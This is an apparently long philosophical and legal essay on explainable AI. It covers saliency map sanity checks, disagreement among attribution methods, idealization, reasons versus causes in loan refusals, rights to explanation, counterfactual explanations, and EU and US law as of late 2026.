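A simple test can check whether a saliency map depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, block by block from the output end, until nothing it had learned was left. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change as the weights are replaced. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed. Plain gradients, the method of Simonyan and colleagues, and Grad-CAM passed the test.

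After the randomization, people could still make out a bird in the integrated gradients map, but the signs of the numbers, which mark pixels as counting for or against the label, no longer matched the original. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for its label, although the network had learned no real connection between digits and labels. The researchers also found such maps strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without a trained model. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird in a map for "bird" may well conclude that the network recognised the bird.

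Later work partly confirmed these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that methods respond to randomization if they leave the gradients unmodified, unlike Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values. However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation also passed on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. One possible reason is that almost any map will highlight the bird in an ordinary photograph of a single bird. Passing is weak evidence for a method in any case, because a map can change with the weights and still mark the wrong pixels. Afroogh and colleagues overstate the 2018 experiments when they conclude that XAI algorithms give the same explanation whatever the model, since this held for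 only some of the methods tested.

Different post hoc methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 of them had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. On a neural network trained on COMPAS data, which has only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely on which patches of a picture mattered (a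 rank correlation of 0.90), while two gradient methods that rated single pixels did not agree at all (0.001).

Some of this disagreement is between correct answers. On the COMPAS data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients agreed with a method that multiplies each gradient by the input, but these two methods disagreed with the first two. The calculations that Adebayo and colleagues give for a simple weighted sum suggest why. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad return an input's weight, whereas integrated gradients also accounts for how far the input is from a reference value. If an applicant's income has a large weight but equals the reference, plain gradients give it a large score and integrated gradients gives it a score of zero, and both are correct, as in the loan example.

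The data scientists did not treat them this way. Nearly all told Krishna and colleagues that they could not directly compare the numbers from different methods, but they still expected the methods to agree on which inputs mattered most. In a separate online study, participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods disagree less about them. This might spare users some confusion, but agreement produced by training is no longer independent evidence that any of the methods is right.

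Explanation methods can also highlight inputs that have nothing to do with the outcome. Suppose a credit bureau's rating equals a person's reliability plus one point for every year of age, and age is unrelated to reliability. A good model of reliability would subtract age from the rating. An attribution would then give age a substantial share, and a reader might wrongly infer that older people are less reliable. Statisticians call an input like age here a suppressor variable. The attribution is faithful, because the model does use age, although Afroogh and colleagues count such cases among the failures of XAI. The reader's mistake is to treat a fact about the model as a fact about borrowers. In Rudin's race example, by contrast, the explanation cites an input that the model does not use.

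When an explanation looks wrong, it can be hard to tell whether the model or the explanation is at fault. Afroogh and colleagues describe a system that used a language model to choose the scanning protocol for neuroradiology patients. Deleting the words that an attribution method highlighted made the system much less accurate, which suggests that it relied on them. Yet experts found that the highlighted words were often generic and left out clinically decisive ones. Afroogh and colleagues say at one point that the highlighting misrepresented the model's reasoning, but elsewhere they say that nobody knows whether the model or the explanation was at fault. The second position fits the evidence better, since the deletion test gives some reason to blame the model.

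### Fleisher's reply

Fleisher accepts much of this criticism but rejects the rationalization objection, which he restates in a more modest form. In this version, XAI explanations probably do not provide a significant degree of understanding, because they come from models that compute a different function from the black box and match its outputs imperfectly. Fleisher grants both faults but denies that they prevent understanding, because many successful scientific models share them.

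One of Fleisher's examples is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume, quantity and temperature of a gas. It treats the molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another. No such gas exists, and the van der Waals equation, which includes these effects, is more accurate. Students who learn the simpler law still come to understand something about gases. Another example is a model of why vampire bats feed blood to hungry neighbours. In the model, bats that return favours do better in the long run. It assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which is false of bats, but this removes the effects of chance and genetic mixing so that biologists can see the benefit of returning favours by itself.

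Philosophers call deliberate falsehoods of this kind idealizations, and Fleisher argues that LIME's falsehoods serve the same purpose. A weighted sum with a few terms is simple enough to follow. Setting the weights of other inputs to zero marks them as making no important difference, as the gas law does with the attraction between molecules. LIME also concentrates on variants close to the actual case, so it picks out the effects of small changes, the kind an applicant is most likely to be able to make.

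False statements can also be simple, so Fleisher treats these benefits only as evidence that a falsehood is an idealization and not a mistake. The model must also predict well. One objection is that nobody can check an explanation against the workings of an opaque system. Fleisher replies that scientists who study bat evolution or the climate are in roughly the same position. They judge their models by how well they predict and explain, and Fleisher thinks people should judge XAI the same way. Fleisher admits that many current uses would not pass, partly because the methods disagree. In a talk, *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization* (2023), Fleisher calls this disagreement one of the biggest problems for XAI. Fleisher concludes only that there is no objection in principle.

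The comparison with the ideal gas law is a good answer to the claim that an inaccurate explanation cannot give understanding, but a weaker answer to the claim that people cannot tell where the explanation is wrong. As Fleisher says, scientists know the conditions under which the law is roughly accurate, whereas a loan applicant with a LIME chart doesn't know when the chart is. The comparison is weakest for flagging, which works because any competent user sees at once that the value is false. Physicists know that molecules attract one another, so the law's assumption of zero attraction doesn't mislead them, but an applicant who sees a zero beside "years at current address" will probably believe it. The zero may mean that the model ignores the input, or only that LIME left it out to keep the list short.

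The both-traits rule shows that whether a simplification is acceptable depends on what people use the explanation for. LIME's surrogate correctly identifies both traits as making a difference. The simplification doesn't affect a developer who wants to confirm that the lender's model ignores some third trait, such as marital status. But the surrogate also implies that removing the default would lower the score by 0.5, when it would actually lower it by 1. LIME has idealized away the interaction between the traits, which an applicant needs to know about when deciding what to change.

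### Good idealizations and deceptive ones

Some scientific idealizations have failed, including Einstein's static universe and the mechanical ether once thought to carry light (*De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, 2026). So even if XAI explanations are idealizations, they may be bad ones. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) agrees with Fleisher, against Rudin, that science has not historically required strict fidelity to the truth. Sullivan then asks whether the distortions that XAI methods introduce can be part of a successful idealization or are deceptive, as critics say. Sullivan finds that leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations are both prone to "idealization failure", but suggests remedies.

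*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that a simplified explanation can give genuine understanding if people remain aware of where and how it departs from the truth. This condition is right but demanding. To meet it with LIME, a lender would at least have to tell the applicant the gap between the surrogate's score and the model's, and the size of the changes LIME tried.

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, look for tests that do not require anyone to know the correct explanation, since with an opaque model there is usually nothing to check against. They set two requirements. First, each method must be consistent in itself, giving similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different cases. In symbols,

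if d′(z₁, z₂) < ε, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ, and
if d′(z₁, z₂) > ε′, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) > δ′,

where z is a case together with the model's output, X(z) is its explanation, d′ and d measure how far apart two cases or two explanations are, and the thresholds depend on the context. Parallel conditions apply to similar and different models. Second, different methods with the same goal must agree. Schuster and Boge want the consistency of each method established first, because unreliable methods might agree by luck.

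Several well-known results violate these requirements. The husky and flute maps are nearly the same explanation for very different outputs. In another experiment that Schuster and Boge cite, researchers shifted all the input data by a constant, and several kinds of saliency map changed even though the predictions stayed identical.

Under the both-traits rule, SHAP and LIME pass the agreement test if one compares signs and rankings, as data scientists usually do. Both methods show the applicant's two traits mattering equally and raising the score, but neither reveals what would happen without the default. Schuster and Boge acknowledge that consistency does not guarantee correctness. Their requirement that different models receive different explanations is more helpful. SHAP fails it for the applicant with both traits. For an applicant with only a low income, however, SHAP assigns that trait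 a share of 0.125 under the both-traits rule and 0.375 under the additive rule, so someone who compared explanations for several applicants could tell the rules apart.

A more direct check follows from the advice of Bilodeau and colleagues. The evaluator decides what the recipient will use the explanation for, works out what it would lead them to expect, and runs the model to see whether they would be right. By this standard, an idealization is deceptive if its errors affect the questions people will use it to answer and nothing warns them. The same chart could be a good idealization for the developer but deceptive for the applicant.

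Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, distinguishes intentional from unintentional deception, and Fleisher's comparison with science fits the unintentional kind much better. Physicists have nothing to gain from hiding the attraction between molecules, but a lender may prefer not to reveal its real criteria. In the talk that Hullman describes, von Luxburg argued that guarantees are of little value in cases like the lender's. Different methods give different explanations of the same prediction, so a company can choose one that is faithful by some definition and still conceals important information.

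### Whether a readable account has to be false

Afroogh and colleagues conclude that XAI cannot be both truthful and useful, whatever the method. In what they call the "deep-superficial paradox," an explanation that captures the workings of a complex model is too complicated for most users, while one that users can follow omits or falsifies those workings and gives them a false sense of understanding. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for a fake-review detector, found a similar tension in practice. Explanations close to the model's internals risked seeming opaque or arbitrary to users, while the ones users found helpful risked having little connection to what the model did.

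Fleisher's reply refutes the paradox as an argument that XAI is impossible. If a simplified account can give understanding in physics, then simplifying an explanation does not by itself make the understanding false. The paradox also equates "incomplete" with "unfaithful", although Afroogh and colleagues define them separately in their glossary. For example, the explanation "Without the default, the score would have been 0" is readable and faithful but incomplete.

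There is still a trade-off between simplicity and fidelity. Schuster and Boge quote the philosopher Anders Søgaard, who describes the aim as minimizing a weighted sum of the explanation's size and its discrepancy from the model. LIME's formula has this form. People can choose different points along this trade-off for different purposes, but the paradox covers only the two extremes. Common practice is still open to criticism because users often receive a simplified account with no indication of what it leaves out. Fleisher's reply does not justify this, and Sullivan's findings suggest that it is a problem for the leading methods.

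Afroogh and colleagues also present a formal version, which they compare to Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. Suppose a proxy model explains a black box. If the proxy is incomplete or unfaithful, its relation to the black box is opaque, so a third model has to explain that relation, a fourth has to explain the third, and so on without end. If the proxy is complete and faithful, the black box was already interpretable and the proxy is unnecessary.

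There is no regress, because learning how a proxy differs from a black box requires only running both on the same cases and comparing the results, not building a third model. Physicists can likewise compare the ideal gas law with measurements of real gases. Running both models may miss some differences, but this is the ordinary problem of limited evidence. The other half of the argument contains no contradiction either. If a lender used a post hoc method to find a simple model that matched its black box exactly, it could discard the black box and use the simple model, as Rudin recommends.

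## Causes, reasons and what is owed to a person who is refused

An applicant who asks a lender "Why did you refuse me?" may want a cause, a motivating reason or a normative reason. The cause is the facts about the applicant that led the model to produce its score. The motivating reason is the consideration for which the lender refused. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of refusing, whether or not anyone at the lender acted on it.

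Causes and motivating reasons are easy to confuse. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) quotes an example from the philosopher Maria Alvarez, in which John punches Peter because Peter betrayed him. John's knowledge of the betrayal explains the punch, but his reason for punching Peter is the betrayal itself, a fact about Peter and not about John's mind. Neither the knowledge nor the betrayal shows that John was right to punch him.

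The lender from the earlier examples has a model that scores applicants 1 if they have both a low income and a past default, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the lender refuses everyone who scores 1.

| Kind of answer | What the lender might tell the applicant | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | "Without the default on your record, your score would have been 0." | The model still gives 1 without the default |
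| Motivating reason | "We refused because we did not expect you to repay." | Internal emails show that the bank wanted fewer customers in that district |
| Normative reason | "You are unlikely to be able to repay, and that is a fair ground for refusing a loan." | The applicant is as likely to repay as people the bank accepts |

Suppose the default belongs to a stranger with the same name. The first answer is still true, because the entry did produce the score, and the second is sincere, but the bank had no good reason to refuse. Conversely, if the applicant has large gambling debts that are missing from the model's data, those debts may justify the refusal even though they did not contribute to it.

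Even a perfectly faithful explanation therefore does not settle whether a decision was justified. According to *Artificial intelligence explainability*, XAI methods describe how a prediction came about but do not offer good reasons for it. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, explain that people tend not to notice this gap because they use their own intuition to judge what the explanation describes. Someone who hears that a default lowered a score already believes that defaults matter, so the description sounds like a justification. But people value machine learning partly because it finds patterns that nobody would have guessed, and readers have no intuitions about those patterns to draw on.

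### Explaining a model as if it had beliefs and goals

Human officials rarely describe the processes in their brains when they refuse somebody. A loan officer says something like "I thought you would struggle to repay, and I have to protect the bank's money", and people usually accept an answer of this form as enough to judge the decision by. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that the same form of answer is often enough for a machine, even if it does not reflect how the machine computes its output. The argument runs roughly as follows:

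1. To judge whether a decision was justified, people need an explanation that is short enough to grasp and that predicts reliably what the decider would do in other cases.
2. An explanation in terms of beliefs and goals can do both without describing the mechanism.
3. People accept such explanations from human officials, whose brains are at least as hard to follow as a neural network.
4. A machine that takes over an official's job should meet the same standard, unless something about the case calls for a different one.
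5. So an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals is often enough to judge an automated decision.

A council that bans tall buildings could publish brain scans of its members taken as they voted, but residents would learn much more from hearing that the majority believed the ban would protect local recreation areas.

Zerilli bases the second premise on Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. People who play against a chess computer do this when they assume that it knows the rules and wants to win. They could in principle trace the electric currents instead, but that would take far too long. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the computer literally has beliefs, as long as attributing beliefs to it helps people predict its moves.

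Zerilli applies the idea to a network that takes 80 facts about a prisoner and predicts whether they will reoffend. Its "beliefs" include those facts and the generalisations it learned in training, such as that offenders over 21 are high-risk if their offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness. Someone who knew these generalisations could predict that the network would rate a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence of seriousness 7 as low-risk. Its only goal is to assign risk scores, and Zerilli concedes that this goal is rather trivial compared with its "beliefs".

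On this account, post hoc methods are attempts to state a model's beliefs. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Zerilli restates the explanation as a belief that snow indicates a wolf. Snow is not a property of wolves, so anyone can see, without further detail about the network, that the classification was unjustified.

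There are exceptions. The pneumonia model's prediction that patients with asthma were at lower risk was easy to state, but nobody could evaluate it without knowing how hospitals treated those patients. Some correlations have no known explanation. Engineers also need to know how a system works to repair it.

This is a better defence of simple explanations than the observation that people like them, because it gives a test. A lender's explanation that "our model treats a low income together with a past default as too risky" passes, since it predicts all of the model's outputs. But the test excludes much of what Zerilli wants to defend. LIME's weighted sum for the same applicant predicts the wrong score if the default is removed, and a SHAP attribution makes no prediction about that case.

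A more serious problem with the first premise is that an explanation can predict a model's scores well and still name the wrong grounds for them. Rudin gives the example of an explanation that cites race although the model uses only age and criminal history. Zerilli grants that this explanation would be somewhat misleading but says it would still be valuable if it predicted the scores accurately. Yet Zerilli also says, elsewhere in the paper, that a prisoner who learns that a tool associates Hispanic heritage with criminality has enough to challenge the score in law. If the tool used only age and criminal history, that challenge would rest on a false claim. The prisoner might still have a different complaint, that apparently neutral criteria put one group at a disadvantage, but it would need different evidence. So for judging whether a decision was justified, it matters which considerations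 the model used as well as how well the explanation predicts its scores.

### Do models have reasons?

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) argues that even if XAI methods explain a model's outputs, they don't show its reasons. Zerilli says that they can. Baum and colleagues agree, and argue that a person who acts on a system's recommendation can be responsible for the decision only if an explanation of the recommendation is available. They think an explanation that gives reasons suits this purpose best.

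Graff replies that philosophers have two main kinds of view about how an agent's reasons explain an act, and that neither fits. On the first, such an explanation identifies states of the agent that cause the act or dispose the agent towards it. A motivating reason also involves a normative attitude, because the agent takes some consideration to count in favour of acting. It is unclear how any internal state of a black-box model could amount to taking something to count in favour of a refusal.

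On the second family of views, which is closer to Dennett's, a reason explanation is an interpretation that shows the decision in a positive light from the decider's point of view. Whoever gives such an explanation must be able to accurately answer further questions about why a consideration mattered. The decider must also have concerns and beliefs that other people can recognise. Graff argues that black-box models and the methods that explain them meet neither condition.

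An applicant who is refused a loan can ask the loan officer why an eight-year-old default should still matter. The officer might answer that the bank has found that old defaults predict new ones, or might admit that the rule is silly. A SHAP chart shows how much the default contributed, but not why it should matter, and running SHAP again would only produce another chart of the same kind.

Zerilli could respond that attributing beliefs to a system only has to be useful. That answers an objection about what beliefs really are, but Graff objects to the second family of views because the attribution is not useful in the way reasons are, since it goes no further than the first "why". Graff prefers to describe XAI outputs as causal explanations, and warns that talk of reasons gives users false expectations and may lead them to rely on systems too much.

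Some researchers still hope to find something like reasons inside networks. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining neural networks with reasons*, calculate how strongly a neuron's activity supports a proposition, such as that an image shows the digit 2. These are reasons in the sense of evidence. A neuron's activity might be evidence that an applicant will default although nothing in the network is concerned about defaults. The method could therefore succeed even if Graff is right about motivating reasons.

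In the loan case, the motivating reasons belong to the people at the bank, who chose to predict defaults, chose the cut-off and decided to let the score determine the outcome. Kroll wanted companies to disclose these reasons, and the bank can give them without any XAI method. The bank may be unable to explain why this applicant's particulars led to this score, and any such explanation would give causes rather than reasons.

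### "Fool's gold"

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, use the distinction between motivating and normative reasons to turn the rationalization objection into a legal and moral complaint. They argue that an explanation of a decision should give the actual reason for it, because people use explanations to plan, to contest decisions and to judge whether anyone is to blame. Methods such as LIME and SHAP instead find an account that is consistent with the output, which at best gives a consideration that could have justified the decision. Babic and Cohen call these methods "insincere-by-design" because they present a possible justification as if it were the actual reason.

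Their main analogy is a prisoner who asks a judge's clerk why the judge denied parole. The clerk looks through the morning's decisions and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison. The prisoner had not, so the clerk gives that as the reason. The judge may never have thought about diplomas. The clerk could just as easily have found that everyone who got parole was wearing a blue T-shirt, and would have rejected that explanation only because it sounds absurd. If the prisoner spends a year earning the diploma, it may make no difference.

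They also describe an imaginary law school that uses a neural network to admit students based on their grade average and entrance test score. A straight line approximates the network's curved boundary between admission and rejection. The two almost coincide near the average applicant, but for a student with a test score of 175, the line implies that a grade average of about 3.0 is enough, when the network requires at least 3.4. If the school fits a new line for each student, the lines contradict one another, and students who compare their explanations will conclude that the school lied to somebody.

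The law-school example is sound, but the clerk analogy is unfair to the methods. A clerk who has only one morning's decisions cannot tell a cause from a coincidence. LIME can distinguish them, up to a point, because it tries altered inputs on the model. If shirt colour were an input that the model did not use, changing it would not change the output. The clerk would be more like LIME if the judge reheard the case a thousand times with small alterations.

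Some post hoc explanations also meet Babic and Cohen's own definition of motivating reasons. They say that an algorithm's motivating reasons are roughly those that causally connect its inputs to its prediction, so that changing the inputs would change the result. "Without the default, your score would have been 0" meets this definition. They discuss only LIME and similar methods, so this limits the scope of their argument more than it reveals a mistake in it. What they call a motivating reason is also, in Graff's terms, only a cause. A refused applicant who gets a false statement of the cause still has grounds for objecting, whether or not models have reasons.

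### Whether a good justification would be enough

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield thinks that we shouldn't require the reasons given for a decision to be sincere. As Babic and Cohen present her view, a bank with a black-box model can tell a refused applicant that their credit score or income was too low, provided this is true and the community accepts it as a ground for refusing. The bank can give this reason even if it played no part in the model's output. Mathilde Cohen had argued something similar about judges, whose decisions can be legally valid even when the reasons they state are not their actual reasons.

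Babic and Cohen reply with three examples. Someone on a date says they never go out with men under six feet, but a month later is seeing a man of five foot eight. Saying that height is one of many permissible grounds would be a poor defence. A navy pilot following another aircraft needs to know why the leader slowed down. If the leader slowed because of thick cloud but gives a different reason, the two may collide the next time there is cloud. A racist judge might cite lack of remorse in every harsh sentence for a Black defendant. Each sentence would have an acceptable justification when considered alone, even though the judge never applied that standard to white defendants.

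They accept that courts cannot demand true motives from human judges, who may not know them. But they think it is reasonable to demand a true account of what produced an algorithm's output, at least for interpretable models, where a person can check it.

Three years later, two of the same writers changed their emphasis in *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026). They still call post hoc explanations fool's gold, but say that what matters to the people affected is "a right to a justification, not a right to an explanation". In their example, an algorithm has placed Tom low in a queue for a kidney. LIME would not give Tom the actual reason. It would not give him a good normative reason either, since a procedure for approximating functions does not track moral considerations. A person should instead give Tom an argument that covers how badly he needs the kidney compared with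 others, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and which facts, such as race, the hospital refuses to consider. They compare this to an appeal court, which reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion without investigating the judge's motives.

The two papers are compatible in one respect. The earlier one objected to presenting a justification as the real reason, and a justification openly labelled as one deceives nobody. But labelling doesn't resolve the cases of the pilot and the judge. An applicant who wants to succeed next time needs to know what the model responds to, and can't learn that from an argument that the refusal was fair.

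Judging whether a decision is fair also sometimes requires knowing its causes. Babic and colleagues describe a hospital that treats the sickest flu patients first and finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. They say the policy may stand if the white patients are in fact sicker, but may not if the measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients. To find out which is true, the hospital has to investigate what produced the scores. It could do so by auditing the measure, without explaining any single decision, so the example does not restore the case for giving each patient a SHAP chart. But a justification still depends on how well someone understands the causes.

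### Is there a right to an explanation?

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends such a right in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). Her argument begins with an interest that she calls informed self-advocacy, which is roughly the ability to represent one's own interests to people with power over one's life and to act on those interests:

1. People have a strong interest in informed self-advocacy in hierarchical institutions that they cannot realistically avoid.
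2. To plan for a decision, or to contest it afterwards, they need to know which rules the institution applies and what is supposed to justify those rules.
3. Opaque decision-making deprives them of this knowledge.
4. Institutions can provide it at a tolerable cost.
5. So people have a right to it.

In Vredenburgh's view, the right to explanation covers both causes and normative reasons. Stanford Rewired's *Here’s How to Build Trust in Algorithms* illustrates this with Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin man whom an algorithm rated as likely to reoffend before a judge sentenced him. On this view, a court that tells Loomis his criminal record produced the rating should also explain why a criminal record is a suitable basis for one. The article contrasts this with Facebook's explanation of why a reader saw an advertisement for *The New Yorker*, which was partly that the magazine wanted to reach people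 aged 18 and older.

Opponents mostly attack the fourth premise. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the moral motives for a right to explanation require something that is difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems, and considers judging the systems by their outcomes instead. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg reject a general right in *No right to an explanation*. According to MINT (2025), a research group with which they are affiliated, the paper argues that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted.

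An institution gives a weak reply when it says that a system it chose cannot supply an explanation. A lender that could use a short scoring table but prefers an opaque network has created the difficulty itself. The reply is stronger where the simple model would be much less accurate, because the lender would then refuse some people by mistake in order to give everybody an explanation. Vredenburgh's premise refers to a tolerable burden, and the burden varies with the decision.

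The lawyers Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale raised a different objection in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017). They feared that a right to explanation would be a "transparency fallacy" that seemed to give people a remedy but did not. Most people lack the time and expertise to demand an explanation, understand it and bring a challenge, just as few read the privacy notices they nominally consent to. European law was also unclear about when the right would arise, and the explanations that computer scientists knew how to produce might not be the "meaningful information" it promised. Many of the harms fall on groups, and an explanation of one person's decision does not reveal them, as with the hiring model that shortlisted women half as often as men. Edwards and Veale put more hope in duties that apply without a complaint, such as impact assessments before a system is used and certification by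 outside bodies.

Later work gives Edwards and Veale some support. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) concludes from case studies that explanation techniques are often too complex, too uncertain or too restricted for the conditions under which policymakers work. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) identify four things that giving reasons does in law. It improves decisions, because judges who must write down their reasons think harder. It also lets people contest decisions, shows that a human being took responsibility, and strengthens the decision-maker's authority. They argue that explanations from AI systems do well at strengthening authority but fail at the other three. This is close to what Edwards and Veale had predicted, since such an explanation makes a refusal look more authoritative without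 making it easier to overturn.

This counts against treating explanations to individuals as the main protection against bad automated decisions, but it does not refute Vredenburgh. A right that few people can use may still be a right, and the usual response is to help people use it, as legal aid does.

### What counterfactual explanations assume

Counterfactual explanations can be exactly true of the model and seem to show a refused applicant what to do next, which makes them look like the best explanations to give. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan argue that the usefulness of these explanations depends on assumptions about the applicant's life that the model's data cannot support.

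Suppose a lender gives applicants one point for every £1,000 of income and five points for every year in their current job, and approves anyone with at least 60 points. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has been in their current job for three years scores 45. The lender tells them, truthfully, that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000.

The first assumption is that a change in the inputs corresponds to something the person can do. The counterfactual raises this applicant's income while holding their years in the job fixed. But the most likely way for them to earn £45,000 is to change employers, which resets their years in the job to zero. Their new score would be 45 + 0 = 45, the same as before.

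The search also depends on which changes count as small. Wachter and colleagues' measure scales each change by how much that variable typically varies in the data. If incomes typically vary by £15,000 and time in a job by three years, earning £15,000 more counts as the same size of change as staying three more years, and either would bring the applicant's score to 60. But a variable's spread in the data doesn't measure how hard it is for a particular person to change it. A nurse on a fixed pay scale may have no way to earn £15,000 more, but could stay in the job for another three years.

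Following the advice can also harm parts of a person's life that the lender has no record of. A better-paid job may mean moving away from a parent who needs care, or losing a benefit worth more than the loan. A lender could ask about such things and adjust its advice, but as Barocas and colleagues point out, it would then have to collect much more information about people's private lives to respect their choices.

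Finally, the advice has to remain valid. Suppose the applicant manages to reach £45,000 in the same job a year later, and their four years there bring their score to 65. The original statement was true of the old model, but the lender may have retrained it by then and now require 70. Unless the lender promises to honour the statement for a fixed period, the applicant bears the whole risk of acting on it.

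The lender can usually choose among many counterfactuals. It could tell an applicant that a higher income would have changed the decision, when waiting might have been easier, or it could pick the counterfactual least likely to cause a dispute. Offering several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues recommended, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to choose which ones to offer.

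Applicants may also mistake a statement about the model for a claim about causes in the world. "With a salary of £30,000 you would have got the loan" describes how the model decides, and does not imply that higher pay causes people to repay. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* reports two experiments on this mistake, with 364 participants in all. In the first, people who saw counterfactual explanations became more likely to regard the factors the AI used as causes in the real world. In the second, a warning that AI systems capture correlations, and not necessarily causes, weakened the effect.

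These criticisms apply to counterfactuals used as advice, but counterfactuals hold up better as evidence for challenging a decision. If an applicant who has never defaulted learns that they would have got the loan without the default on their record, they know what to dispute, whether or not they could have changed that factor.

### What the law requires in late 2026

European law gives refused applicants more than it seemed to when the GDPR was new. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. When such a decision is allowed because it is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Article 15 gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision. The words "an explanation of the decision" appear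 only in recital 71, which is part of the non-binding preamble. This is one reason Wachter and colleagues denied that there was a right to an explanation. Other scholars disagreed, and Babic and Cohen list both sides.

The EU's Court of Justice has since settled much of this. In *SCHUFA* (2023), it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score, so a credit agency cannot avoid Article 22 by leaving the final step to its client. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that Article 15 entitles such a person to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step is enough, but it might be enough to tell the person how far different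 data would have changed the result. If the explanation would involve trade secrets, a court or regulator must weigh them against the person's right to it.

Because of the word "actually", a plausible account that played no part in the decision would not satisfy the Court. On this point, European law supports Babic and Cohen's position over Hadfield's. European law also gives some legal standing to counterfactual explanations, which have the weaknesses that Barocas and colleagues identified.

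Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that a person helps to make. If a decision seriously affects someone in a way they consider harmful, they can ask the organisation that made it for clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and recruitment, but only where EU law doesn't already provide it. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, including the rules that classify them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Although Article 86 is in a different chapter, it depends on that classification, so under such a postponement a lender could argue that the article doesn't yet apply to any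 system.

The United States has no general right of this kind, but its rules on credit are older and more specific. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. A statement that the applicant failed to reach the required score or meet the lender's internal standards is not enough. The regulation's official commentary says that the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that more than four are unlikely to help.

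The requirement is easy to meet with a scoring table but hard with a neural network. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* compares two commercial credit models. FICO's produces its own explanations, while CreditOptics, a neural network, needs a separate XAI method. A lender that uses a model like CreditOptics has to satisfy a rule about actual factors with post hoc explanations, which are not always faithful to the model.

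Even with a scoring table, the principal reason depends on which average the lender uses for comparison. Under the commentary, a lender may lawfully select the factors on which an applicant fell furthest below either the average for all applicants or the average for those who only just passed. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 10 for payment history. If all applicants average 35 and 20, the gaps are 15 and 10, so income is the principal reason. If those who only just passed average 30 and 25, the gaps are 10 and 15, so payment history is the principal reason.

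Regulation B requires a lender to state the causes of a refusal, but leaves the question of whether they justify it almost entirely to other rules, such as the Act's ban on discrimination by race or sex. Under the commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender must say so, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

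## Understanding and the feeling of understanding

If a lender tells a refused applicant that the age of their car counted against them, it has explained its decision, but the applicant may understand the lender's model no better than before. Understanding a model means being able to predict its outputs for new cases, say what would change an output, and use the model well, which includes knowing when to ignore it. The sense of understanding is the feeling of having grasped something, and people can have it without any of these abilities.

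For instance, a loan officer who reads the SHAP chart from the earlier loan example may feel that the score now makes sense, but still wrongly predict what the score would be if the same applicant had no default.

Advocates of XAI promise that explanations give people understanding, but this promise is worth little if it refers only to the feeling of understanding. Yet researchers often test it by asking people how well they understand, which measures the feeling rather than the ability.

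### What it takes to understand a model

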